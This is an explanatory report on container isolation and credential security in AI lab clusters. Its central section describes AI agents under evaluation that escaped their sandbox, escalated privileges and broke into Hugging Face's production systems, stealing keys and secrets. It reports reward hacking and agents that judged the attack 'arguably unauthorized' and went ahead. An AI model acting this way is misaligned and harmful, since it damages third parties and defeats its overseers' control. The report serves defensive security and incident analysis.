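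In 2023, researchers found that MIG partitions still shared a cache used to look up memory addresses, and they used it to pass hidden messages between jobs. Two cooperating programs could use such a channel to get data out of a restricted job, but this is much harder than reading a neighbour's memory directly. The partitions also share the driver and the operating-system kernel, so MIG doesn't stop a container escape.

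### Shared services that bypass the container

Pods on separate machines may rely on the same package mirror, file system, monitoring service or management system. An attacker who controls one of these can reach many pods without escaping a container. For example, someone who can alter packages on the laboratory's mirror can run code in every job that installs them. The AI agents in OpenAI's research environment used a shared package service to reach the internet.

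Nanos and colleagues found several such routes between customers of the same GPU provider. One provider used vCluster, software that makes part of a Kubernetes cluster look like a separate cluster to each customer. The customers still shared nodes, which vCluster's documentation advises against. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, network policies didn't properly block traffic between customers, and the kubelets were reachable from the internet.

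This combination gave an attacker three possible ways to run code in another customer's environment. The testers demonstrated one against a second account of their own. Another customer on the cluster served AI models to the public, so an attacker might have been able to read its users' prompts or change the replies. The provider fixed the problems, but only after the testers followed up several times over a few months.

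A different provider stored monitoring data for all its customers together and separated it only in the dashboard each customer saw. The key behind the dashboard could read every customer's data, such as project names, pod names and GPU use. Those customers included banks and a national intelligence agency. On another provider's cluster, a default network setting that should have been off let the testers list 532 machine names and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers.

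Even a customer who rents a whole machine could be affected by the previous customer's tampering. Some network cards contain a small computer that enforces the provider's firewall rules, and Nanos and colleagues found at least one machine on which a customer with root could reach this computer. Reinstalling the machine doesn't erase changes made to the card.

Nanos and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so their results show that these routes exist at commercial providers but not how common they are.

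### The Brev breach

A provider's management system often holds credentials for every customer's machine. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that NVIDIA detected unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October 2026 on Brev, its service for setting up GPU machines in the cloud. NVIDIA told customers that the intruders may have obtained SSH keys that Brev had set up for access to customers' machines.

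Anyone with such a key could log in to the customer's machine directly and probably control the containers on it, even if the customer had dropped every capability and patched every runtime. SSH keys also don't expire by default, so a copy made on the first day would have worked until NVIDIA replaced the key.

NVIDIA replaced the affected keys on customers' machines and reported no evidence of misuse. HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how the attack worked or how far it reached. It is therefore unclear whether the intruders used any of the keys, so the case shows the risk of this design but not a known loss. The article also cites a Wiz report that attackers hit nine AI platforms that October.

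At least one other service is built like Brev. A GPU provider confirmed to Nanos and colleagues that its own key gave root access to every node in the cluster they were testing. Customers can reduce the risk by accepting SSH connections only from known addresses. They can also remove the provider's key after setup, if the service works without it.

### Stronger boundaries and their costs

Laboratories can put more between pods than an ordinary container does, but some of the options work poorly with GPUs.

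| Boundary | How it separates pods | GPU support | Cost | What pods still share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | Root in the container is an ordinary user on the node | Listed as unsupported by NVIDIA's GPU Operator | Little slowdown | Kernel and GPU driver |
| gVisor | A separate program handles most system calls | Some GPUs and driver versions | In 2019 tests, system calls at least 2.2 times slower and some file opens 216 times slower | GPU driver and part of the kernel |
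| Lightweight virtual machines | Each pod has its own kernel | Usually whole GPUs | Without a GPU, as little as 5 MB of memory and 125 milliseconds to start; more with a GPU | Hypervisor and hardware |
| Dedicated nodes | Each node runs one team's pods | Full | No slowdown, but idle GPUs | Kubernetes API, network and storage |
| Separate clusters | Each team has its own nodes and API | Full | No slowdown, but idle GPUs and more administration | The provider's management system and any common storage or registry |

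User namespaces would be the easiest improvement. With them, a process that escapes from its container has few rights on the node, because the node treats it as an ordinary user. The developers of runc recommended them as a defence against the flaws of November 2025. But NVIDIA lists them as unsupported for GPU pods in version 26.3.1 of the GPU Operator. One of NVIDIA's helper programs can't read the container's configuration, so the container fails to start. NVIDIA suggests leaving user namespaces off for these pods, and its notes up to version 26.7.0 list no fix. A laboratory can still use them for notebooks without a GPU.

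gVisor puts a program between the container and the node's kernel. This program handles most system calls itself, so a container has fewer ways to attack the kernel. For GPU work, however, it passes requests on to NVIDIA's driver on the node, and a flaw in the driver may remain within an attacker's reach. The slowdowns in the table come from researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. gVisor's developers have since changed how it handles files, so current versions are probably faster. Training spends much of its time on the GPU, where gVisor adds little delay, but a job that loads millions of small files could slow down noticeably.

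A lightweight virtual machine gives each pod its own kernel. Kata Containers is a widely used system that does this, and its *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes how the node detaches a GPU from the node's driver and hands it to the virtual machine, where NVIDIA's driver then runs. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that driver controls that virtual machine's kernel, but still has to break through the hypervisor to reach anyone else.

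The start-up and memory figures in the table come from Amazon's Firecracker, which doesn't support GPUs in this way. Virtual machines with GPUs take longer to start because they have to set up the card and load its driver. NVIDIA's newest notes also describe a scheduling problem in which Kubernetes can allocate the same GPU to a container and a virtual machine, and the one that starts second fails. NVIDIA suggests submitting such jobs one at a time or keeping the two types on separate nodes.

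Dedicated nodes are easier to set up and don't slow jobs down, but they waste capacity when a team can't fill a node. If a team's only job needs two of a node's eight GPUs, the other six sit idle. According to the Kubernetes documentation, dedicated nodes make the risk that a container escape will expose other teams' information only "slightly lower", because the teams still share the Kubernetes API and an attacker may be able to move between nodes. Still, the attacker would have to move to another node before reaching another team's files and memory.

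For clusters whose users work directly with the Kubernetes API, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends strict network policies and pods sandboxed in a lightweight virtual machine or a system such as gVisor. It assumes that these users run untrusted code. Researchers who trust one another still do, because their jobs run other people's code. A laboratory that can't put every job in a virtual machine could start with jobs that run AI agents or unfamiliar code, and give dedicated nodes to jobs that handle its most valuable data.

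Using separate clusters also removes the shared Kubernetes API. But if both clusters mount the same home directories, a researcher's jobs in one cluster can still read a key she saved while working in the other.

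## The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Both companies published long accounts of what went wrong, making this the most complete public example of how exposed credentials and weak isolation can combine.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, carried out a smaller part. The agents left their evaluation environment through a shared package service, an internal server that supplies software packages to research workloads. They then looked for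 solutions to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI gave each evaluation run its own container and controlled the run's network access separately. The runs had to install software, but OpenAI didn't want them to contact public package sites directly, so it let them use the package service. Many runs logged in to the service with the same credential.

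A container separates processes on one machine, but it has no effect on how a service elsewhere identifies its callers. If a hundred runs send the same credential, the service treats them as one user. It can't use that credential to give one run fewer permissions than another or to keep their data apart, and the user name in its log doesn't show which run made a request. Revoking the credential to stop one misbehaving run would also cut off the other ninety-nine. Horatau (2026), writing as a security engineer in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, likewise says that these separate containers were a single workload to the service.

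On 26 June, agents used a flaw in the service to turn the shared credential into administrator access. The flaw could have done damage even if each run had had its own credential. But because the runs shared one, any run could repeat what had worked for another, and the service could not easily tell the runs apart.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet when it wasn't supposed to have access. On 27 June, the day after the agents became administrators, a monitoring tool detected something in the research environment scanning the network for services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was using the package service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, so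 it continued.

OpenAI doesn't explain that decision. Responders had already established that the activity had spread to a shared service, but they may still have thought the scan was part of the test, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking.

The agents' heavy use of the package service made it unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

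Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent used a different flaw to reach the public internet through the rebuilt service.

OpenAI was right to remove the shared credential, but this was not enough. The runs could still reach the service, which could still reach the internet. The service also accepted some requests with no credential, and on 9 July it issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Giving every job its own password does little for a laboratory if the service doesn't always require one.

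### From public tokens to production credentials

The agents' first credentials for Hugging Face were tokens that users had leaked. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on the site, confirmed that they gave write access to the users' accounts, and shared them with other agents. The agents also found a leaked login for a storage account on another company's platform, which they used to store stolen credentials. In May, agents in an unrelated workload had found and used six other exposed tokens, though OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the intrusion. As in the scans of public code and images, the owners had not disabled leaked credentials.

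A user token gives access to an account, not to the company's servers. The agents got further by uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, where dataset workers process uploaded data so that the site can display it. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a worker that had opened the dataset returned its environment variables, which included production credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud account. Other agents had the credentials within half an hour. At this point no agent had run a command on the company's machines.

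At 16:07 UTC, an agent used another flaw to run a command on a worker. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. They also collected temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service, which let them act as the node.

A GPT-5.6 Sol agent used the node's identity to query the Kubernetes API and could read the records of that node and its pod. Although the credential was valid, the limit on what a node may read worked as intended, and Kubernetes refused the agent's requests for wider listings and for Secrets.

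### Root on a node and a store of 136 keys

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports that the agents obtained 24-hour tokens for the service accounts of a storage driver, the software that attaches storage volumes to pods. The driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used this permission to start a privileged pod with the node's disk mounted, which gave them root on the node. They then spread to eleven nodes. OpenAI's report confirms root access on "at least one production node".

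Hugging Face acknowledged that it had no policy to reject such pods and that the driver's role was too broad, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*. Delinea sells products that control privileged access.

The agents could now read the cluster's Secrets, one of which contained 136 keys. From this and other Secrets they collected database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging system, a private key for its source code and dozens of keys for outside services. Two of the credentials gave them access well beyond the cluster.

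One credential belonged to a connector, a tool that gives staff and software access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for several clusters and given it full administrative rights. Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used it to list about 54 destinations. OpenAI reports that the credential gave the agents administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, which they used to read its inventory. trackr.live relays Hugging Face's statement that the agents had administrator access to two clusters within one second. OpenAI also describes a privileged pod that agents created in another connected cluster, so the companies may be counting the same events differently.

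The other was a key for Tailscale, which Hugging Face used to run its private network. Automated test machines used the key to join the network, and because it was reusable, the agents could enrol any number of devices. Tailscale reports that they enrolled 181. One was a container outside Hugging Face that belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. The agents had taken it over through an application that required no login. They did not exploit any flaw in Tailscale's software.

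Hugging Face protected its source code with network restrictions as well as credentials. The enrolled devices were inside the network, so the restrictions no longer kept out the agents, which downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July the agents changed one repository and triggered its automated tests, but the change never reached production.

According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one pod to having administrative and host-level access in several clusters. Much of what they sought was evaluation data. They downloaded a private 731 MB file related to the tests, and one GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

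### What the 17,600 actions include

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions from logs and sorts them into about 6,280 groups. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* dates the actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Press accounts usually give a total of 17,600 actions, but many of these took place outside Hugging Face's production systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the agents entered those systems on 11 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 4,914 actions, or 28%, came before that date, many of them in the container at Modal. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

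### Detection and containment at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion when the language model it uses to sort security alerts linked several signals. The company acknowledged, in a passage that Delinea cites, that the system then failed to escalate the finding. The agents did most of their work over the weekend, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents took credentials from the first worker.

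Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules look for the kinds of behaviour involved. More rules might have produced earlier signals, but Hugging Face already had a correct signal that did not reach anyone in time. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents' programs restarted themselves across the eleven nodes, so deleting the agents' pods would not have been enough. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised nodes, closed the flaws in its dataset processing and set stricter rules for which pods its clusters accept. It also replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken and began replacing others as a precaution. Replacing credentials mattered because the agents had put encrypted copies of some Secrets in public storage, and rebuilding the nodes would not remove those copies.

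The company found no tampering with public models, public datasets, container images or published packages. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it was still investigating whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data.

Its investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, which refused because the logs were full of attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside AI provider, which might leak them, as Dragos's experiment showed.

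### The 956 secrets at OpenAI

OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's research systems. Some used a publicly known flaw in the operating-system kernel to escape from a container and get root on its node. In a separate run, agents using a different internal model found a copy of the package service's signing key, which earlier agents had left where anyone in the environment could read it. They used it to make themselves administrators again, then gained full control of a Kubernetes cluster.

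The agents then used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret manager, including master keys for the package service and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that none of this contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. As with Kubernetes Secrets, encryption did not protect the secrets from callers who had permission to read them.

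The monitoring tool had already raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day about unusual activity involving the package service's cloud identities. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the storage account the agents had been using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

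### What OpenAI changed

Early on 20 July, responders shut down six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and began requiring a lightweight virtual machine for every workload in that research environment. At first it also denied these workloads all outbound network access. It cut off the package service and later removed it from the environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

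OpenAI has since added a second, independent layer of network controls, so an agent that gets past its sandbox's limits still faces the cluster's limits. It is placing decoys to reveal intruders and building tools that can stop every run of a given evaluation at once. After an alert of the highest severity, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the network scan of 27 June, it would have favoured stopping the run, because the responders already knew the alert was real.

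OpenAI gives a result for only one of its new defences, a system that monitors the reasoning a model writes as it works. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system did not cover these evaluations at the time. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve the monitors' detection of such behaviour, and an incident that unfolded differently would be a harder test.

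### Which controls failed

The first two columns of this table draw on the companies' reports and on analyses of those reports. The last column is inference, because nobody has rerun the incident with these controls in place.

| Step | Control that was absent or failed | Control that might have stopped it (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become administrators of OpenAI's package service, 26 June | Many runs shared one credential, and a flaw let them extend its permissions | A separate, read-only set of packages for each run |
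| The evaluation continues after an alert, 27 June | On-call staff saw no need to stop it | A rule to pause any run that attacks a shared system |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | The rebuilt service still had a route to the internet | A package store filled in advance, with no outbound connections |
| Agents use 14 users' tokens, 10 July | The tokens were public and still worked | Scanning public datasets and revoking any tokens found |
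| A worker reveals its environment variables, 11 July | The worker that opened untrusted datasets held production credentials | Opening datasets in a sandbox that holds no credentials |
| Agents get root on a node, 11 July | The storage driver's role was too broad, and no policy rejected privileged pods | A narrower role or a policy against such pods |
| Agents read 136 keys, 11 July | Many long-lived keys were stored in one Secret | Short-lived credentials, or a proxy that uses a key without revealing it |
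| Agents gain administrator access through the connector, 11–12 July | One powerful credential worked for several clusters | A separate credential with fewer permissions for each cluster |
| Agents enrol 181 devices in the private network | The network key was reusable | A single-use key that expires quickly |
| Agents read 956 secrets at OpenAI, 19 July | Stolen cloud credentials could read a large number of secrets | Permission to read only the secrets that each service needs |

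Any one of these controls might only have delayed the agents. When OpenAI blocked one route to the internet, the agents found another within about a day of the evaluation resuming, and they worked on several ways into Hugging Face's workers at the same time. Many of the flaws were previously unknown, so prompt updates would not have fixed them. Keeping production credentials off the workers is more likely to help than a control aimed at a particular flaw, because the agents would have found little there whichever flaw they used.

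### Security failure or model behaviour?

Horatau considers the incident an ordinary security failure. He argues that web browser designers assume an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI trained a model to find flaws and be persistent, then put it in an environment where every run could reach a shared service with internet access. He thinks most of what the company presents as evidence of the model's ability depended just as much on weaknesses in that environment.

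The evidence on credentials largely supports him. A human intruder could have used the leaked tokens, the service account with excessive permissions, the reusable network key and the Secret full of long-lived keys. OpenAI's responders also saw the attack on the package service and let the run continue.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents stole the service's signing key on 13 July, a week after the rebuild. Horatau is therefore probably wrong that OpenAI's clean-up after the first compromise left behind the key that agents used on 19 July. The key was probably still there because OpenAI hadn't noticed the theft, which is a failure of detection more than of clean-up.

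OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that its safeguards fell short but treats the models' behaviour as a separate problem. The agents were trying to get a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. They also rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training had sometimes rewarded those attempts.

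Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead anyway. Others had the same opportunity and declined. Weak security can't explain the difference, because both groups were in the same environment.

The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. Most had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they expected the grader to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

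Outside opinion is also divided. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the incident implies. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it explored what it could do.

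Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (August 2026). That period excludes the training in May and June, when OpenAI believes the behaviour developed, and the decision of 27 June.

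An experiment that OpenAI ran after the incident provides the most direct evidence that behaviour matters separately. OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and supporting software that its customers' models normally have. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The results, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that a model's setup can greatly change how it behaves on the same kind of task.

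The documented facts therefore support Horatau's account of how the intrusion succeeded and OpenAI's account of why it began. Familiar weaknesses let the agents move from one credential to the next, but no person had told them to attack Hugging Face. Improving the models' behaviour would not stop a human thief who found the same keys. It might not be enough to stop agents either, because a laboratory may run thousands of them, and in this intrusion a single agent that found 14 working tokens could pass them to all the others.

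## Secret managers, short-lived credentials and credential proxies

Besides secret managers and workload identity, a laboratory can use a credential proxy, which holds a long-lived key and adds it to the pod's requests. All three keep the key out of the pod's image and job template, but each leaves something different for a malicious package to steal.

| Design | How the pod proves its identity | Where plain text remains | What a malicious package in the pod can take |
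|---|---|---|---|
| Secret manager | Service account token or another identity document | The manager's memory and the pod | The key |
| Workload identity | Signed service account token | The token and temporary credentials, both in the pod | Credentials that usually expire within hours |
| Credential proxy | Its position in the pod or network, a token or a restricted key | The proxy | Use of the key for as long as it can reach the proxy |

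### Fetching a key from a secret manager

A secret manager such as HashiCorp Vault can store the researcher's tracker key encrypted, but her pod has to log in to fetch it. Giving the pod a password would leave the key exposed, because a thief could steal the password and use it to fetch the key.

The pod can instead send the service account token the cluster has already given it. The manager submits the token to TokenReview, a Kubernetes API function that checks whether a token is valid and whom it belongs to. The manager then checks its own rules for that service account, decrypts the key, sends it over an encrypted connection and logs the release. The token stops working soon after the pod is deleted, so a copy from a finished job can't then be used to log in to a manager that checks tokens this way.

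*AI Identity* (2026) reports that a newer version of the secret manager Vault, 1.21, accepts identity documents in the format of SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, so a program that already has one needs no separate login. A service on the node usually issues these documents after checking which pod is asking, so an attacker with root on the node can probably get documents for the other pods there.

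Once the pod has the key, the secret manager can no longer protect it, because the key is in plain text in the program's memory and often in a file. The manager's log shows that the pod fetched the key but not what happened to it afterwards. Some setups also copy the key into an ordinary Kubernetes Secret, which colleagues may be able to mount.

Some secret managers can create a new credential for each request. For a database, the manager holds an administrator's password, uses it to create a temporary user for the pod, and deletes that user after a set time. A stolen login therefore expires, and its user name shows which pod it came from.

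### KubeKeeper

Many laboratories will keep using Kubernetes Secrets, so it would help to make them safer. In *KubeKeeper*, Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis describe a Stony Brook University system that lets only named pods read a Secret. They consider attackers who have taken over a container, and users or service accounts with more permissions than they need. They assume that neither kind of attacker has taken over the cluster's central components or can rewrite its permission rules.

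The Secret's owner gives it a label and a list of authorised pods, which a tool can compile from the application's configuration files. When the owner creates the Secret, KubeKeeper intercepts the request and encrypts the value with a key unique to that Secret, so Kubernetes stores only the encrypted version. When someone creates a pod that needs the Secret, KubeKeeper rejects the pod if it isn't on the list. Otherwise, it adds a small container that runs first, decrypts the value and leaves it in memory that the main container can read.

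Rostamipoor and colleagues scanned the configuration files of 498 Kubernetes applications and found that 202 (41%) had permissions that could expose Secrets. They turned on optional settings that add permissions, so the share may be lower in normal installations. The researchers conclude from KubeKeeper's design that it protects all 202, but they tested actual attacks on only four applications in a small cluster, one for each type of excessive permission. KubeKeeper stopped all four attacks, either by refusing the request or by leaving the attacker with only encrypted data.

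Applications need no code changes, and Secrets without the label work as before, though compatibility was not tested separately. However, a program that reads a protected Secret directly through the API gets the encrypted version, and the prototype can't supply Secrets as environment variables. When a Secret changes, a running pod keeps the old value until it restarts, and a restart would interrupt a long training job.

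The researchers measured overhead by starting ten pods from each of seven common container images, with and without a protected Secret. KubeKeeper added less than a second on average, and their timestamps could not show a finer difference. It adds no delay after startup because decryption finishes before the main program starts. None of the pods ran a GPU job, but an extra second would matter little to a job that runs for hours.

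A laboratory would need to fix weaknesses in the prototype. The decrypting container's image contains the key that unlocks all the others on a node, so someone who can download that image and read both the Secret and the pod's record could decrypt the value. The researchers recommend fetching this key from a secret manager instead. KubeKeeper identifies a pod by its name, type and namespace, so a colleague who can create pods in the same namespace might be able to reuse the name of a finished training job, though the paper does not test this. KubeKeeper also does not stop a malicious package inside an authorised pod from reading the Secret.

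### Exchanging a pod token for cloud credentials

Workload identity removes the stored key. Johnson (2025), in *Securing Cloud Access with Kubernetes Workload Identity*, shows how to set it up on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The details differ, but the exchange generally works like this:

1. An administrator tells the cloud to trust tokens signed by the cluster, and specifies which service account may use which cloud permissions.
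2. The researcher's job template names that service account. Kubernetes puts a signed token in a file in her pod. The token states who issued it, which namespace and service account it belongs to, and which service should accept it.
3. The cloud provider's software library, running in her pod, sends the token to the cloud's exchange.
4. The exchange checks the signature and expiry time, and compares the token's contents with the administrator's rules.
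5. The exchange returns temporary credentials, which her code uses to read the training data. The library repeats the exchange before they expire.

The cluster's signature replaces a password at the first login. Nobody has to paste a cloud key into a notebook, so there is none to leak through Git or an image. The identity token and the temporary credentials are still plain text in the pod, and the cluster still has a private signing key to protect. In the July intrusion, the agents found a signing key among Hugging Face's Secrets and used it to make their own valid short-lived tokens, according to SecureLayer7, which sells security testing.

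"Short-lived" credentials also vary in how long they last. According to Johnson, the identity token lasts an hour by default on Microsoft's Kubernetes service and a day on Amazon's. On Google's, it is the pod's ordinary service account token, which can be valid for a year. For pods that need access to a different company's cloud, his examples request a one-hour token with that cloud as its named recipient.

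Workload identity helps only with services that accept such tokens, and the researcher's experiment tracker or model hub may still require an API key. Johnson suggests that organisations allow three months to set up workload identity within one cloud and six to extend it across clouds.

### How much expiry helps

Suppose a token has lifetime L and a thief copies it at a uniformly random moment during that lifetime. The time it has left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the probability that it still works at time t after the theft is max(0, 1 − t/L).

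| Delay between theft and use | One-hour token | One-day token | 90-day key | One-year key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.3% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 minutes | 90.0% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 95.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| 30 days | 0% | 0% | 66.7% | 91.8% |

Expiry therefore limits the late use of leaked credentials but does little against a thief who uses them at once. A one-hour token found in a log a day after it leaked has expired, but a one-year key found there would almost certainly still work. A malicious package that uses stolen credentials within a minute can do nearly as much with the one-hour token as with the one-year key.

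The formula slightly understates the thief's chances with pod tokens, because Kubernetes replaces them early. According to the guide *Kubernetes service account tokens*, the node starts trying to replace a token after 80% of its lifetime or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. A one-hour token is therefore normally no more than 48 minutes old when the thief copies it, and works for at least another 12 minutes. Half an hour after the theft, it has a 62.5% chance of still working, compared with 50% under the formula.

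A stolen identity token can also give access after it expires. A thief who exchanges it in its last minute for one-hour storage credentials can use them for the full hour. With Amazon's default one-day identity token, the thief could keep getting new storage credentials for most of a day, even after the training job has finished.

None of these limits applies to an attacker who is still inside the pod. Kubernetes keeps writing new tokens to the same file, so the attacker can read each one as it arrives. A malicious package in a two-week training job therefore has access for the full two weeks, even if each token expires after an hour.

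The attacker may also be able to request tokens for other identities from any pod whose service account has permission to create tokens. SecureLayer7's *What is Kubernetes TokenRequest abuse?* describes this attack and warns that a detector built to find old, long-lived tokens would miss the new ones. Administrators can remove that permission from most accounts and set a maximum token lifetime. According to Kubernetes' documentation, they can also tie a token to a particular object, such as a Secret or a node, and cancel the token by deleting the object.

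Services can also require proof of possession, which means that the caller must show that it controls a private key as well as presenting the token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this makes stolen tokens harder to reuse but doesn't prove that the request serves an authorised purpose. Proof of possession helps most when the private key is stored in a security chip and can't be copied out. Tailscale offers such storage for devices on its private networks, but turned it off by default on Linux and Windows because of problems with some users' hardware.

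### How quickly thieves use planted credentials

How much expiry helps in practice depends on the delay, and several experiments have tried to measure it by leaking decoy credentials on purpose.

The most detailed study is Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026). Codatus, which is developing a service that alerts teams to changes in repository settings, put a working AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first use of a key came after six minutes, and most repositories that had visitors got their first after about eight minutes. Outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation accounted for 126 of these uses and only checked that the keys worked. Five came from a machine that also listed the account's servers and databases.

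Thirty-eight of the 139 uses came after Codatus had made the repository private again, so making a repository private doesn't stop people from using keys that have already leaked. Amazon restricted the keys after an alert from GitHub, but this took between 4.5 and 9 hours. One-hour tokens would have expired before Amazon acted, though most would still have worked at the six-minute mark.

How soon someone tries a leaked key depends heavily on where it leaks. For *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security put decoy AWS keys in one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. In the first hour, it recorded 43 uses of the GitHub key and two of the GitLab key. Nobody used the Bitbucket key within 48 hours. Truffle Security attributes this to how easily each site lets programs find new code. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, similarly found that people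 tested its GitHub keys within minutes but took days to test keys posted elsewhere. Almost all the attempts on GitHub came from one company, so these counts include security firms as well as thieves.

Clutch Security (2024), which sells security for machine credentials, reports that attackers used some of its planted credentials in under a minute. The thief in ai.rud.is's honeypot took ten seconds to use the credentials planted there.

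These experiments mostly measure the time from a key's publication to its first use, which includes the time a thief took to find it. The delay in the formula starts when the thief copies the key, so it can only be shorter than the measured time. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) used a method that could separate the time before copying from the time after. The researchers left a password for a decoy server in public cloud storage and changed it every hour. When someone logged in, the researchers could tell from the password which download it had come from, even if the person had switched to a different internet address.

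All of these credentials were in public places. Thieves may be slower to find a key in a private notebook, but a malicious package in a training pod can use a key there immediately, without searching the internet for it.

### Scheduled rotation and revocation

Rotation means replacing a credential and disabling the old one. Many organisations do this on a schedule, such as every 90 days. Clutch Security argues that scheduled rotation is inefficient and gives a false sense of security because attackers act much faster than the schedule. The experiments support the claim about attackers' speed. A key rotated every 90 days that leaks at a random time stays valid for another 45 days on average, and even daily rotation would have stopped few of the first attempts on GitHub.

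Many leaked keys stay usable for months or years, and scheduled rotation would shorten that period. In autumn 2025, Truffle Security found about 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket and notified users and service providers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. If the owners had replaced these keys every 90 days and disabled the old ones, none would still have worked by then. The company also reports that 63.7% of developers made no attempt to fix the leak. Many others only replaced the key in the current version of the file, which left the old key in the repository's history.

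Revoking a key as soon as a leak is detected is better than waiting for scheduled rotation, and a program can do it faster than a person. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, the company's scanner found a GitHub token and revoked it 12 seconds after it was uploaded. This was faster than every scraper in the company's own test, but slower than the thief who needed ten seconds. The method works only if the provider lets programs revoke its keys and the scanner recognises them. Automatic revocation can also stop a training job that is using the key, so some laboratories may prefer to have a person confirm it for their most important jobs.

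Short-lived credentials avoid much of this work because they are designed to be replaced. If a service offers only long-lived keys, a laboratory needs a schedule for replacing them and a quick way to revoke any that leak.

### Adding the credential at a proxy

A credential proxy keeps the long-lived key out of the container that runs the workload. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one built for AI agents in healthcare, after an audit found keys in start-up files, in environment files and in configuration files that any user could read. The proxy runs in a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the reply. The proxy can also restrict the destination, size and rate of requests.

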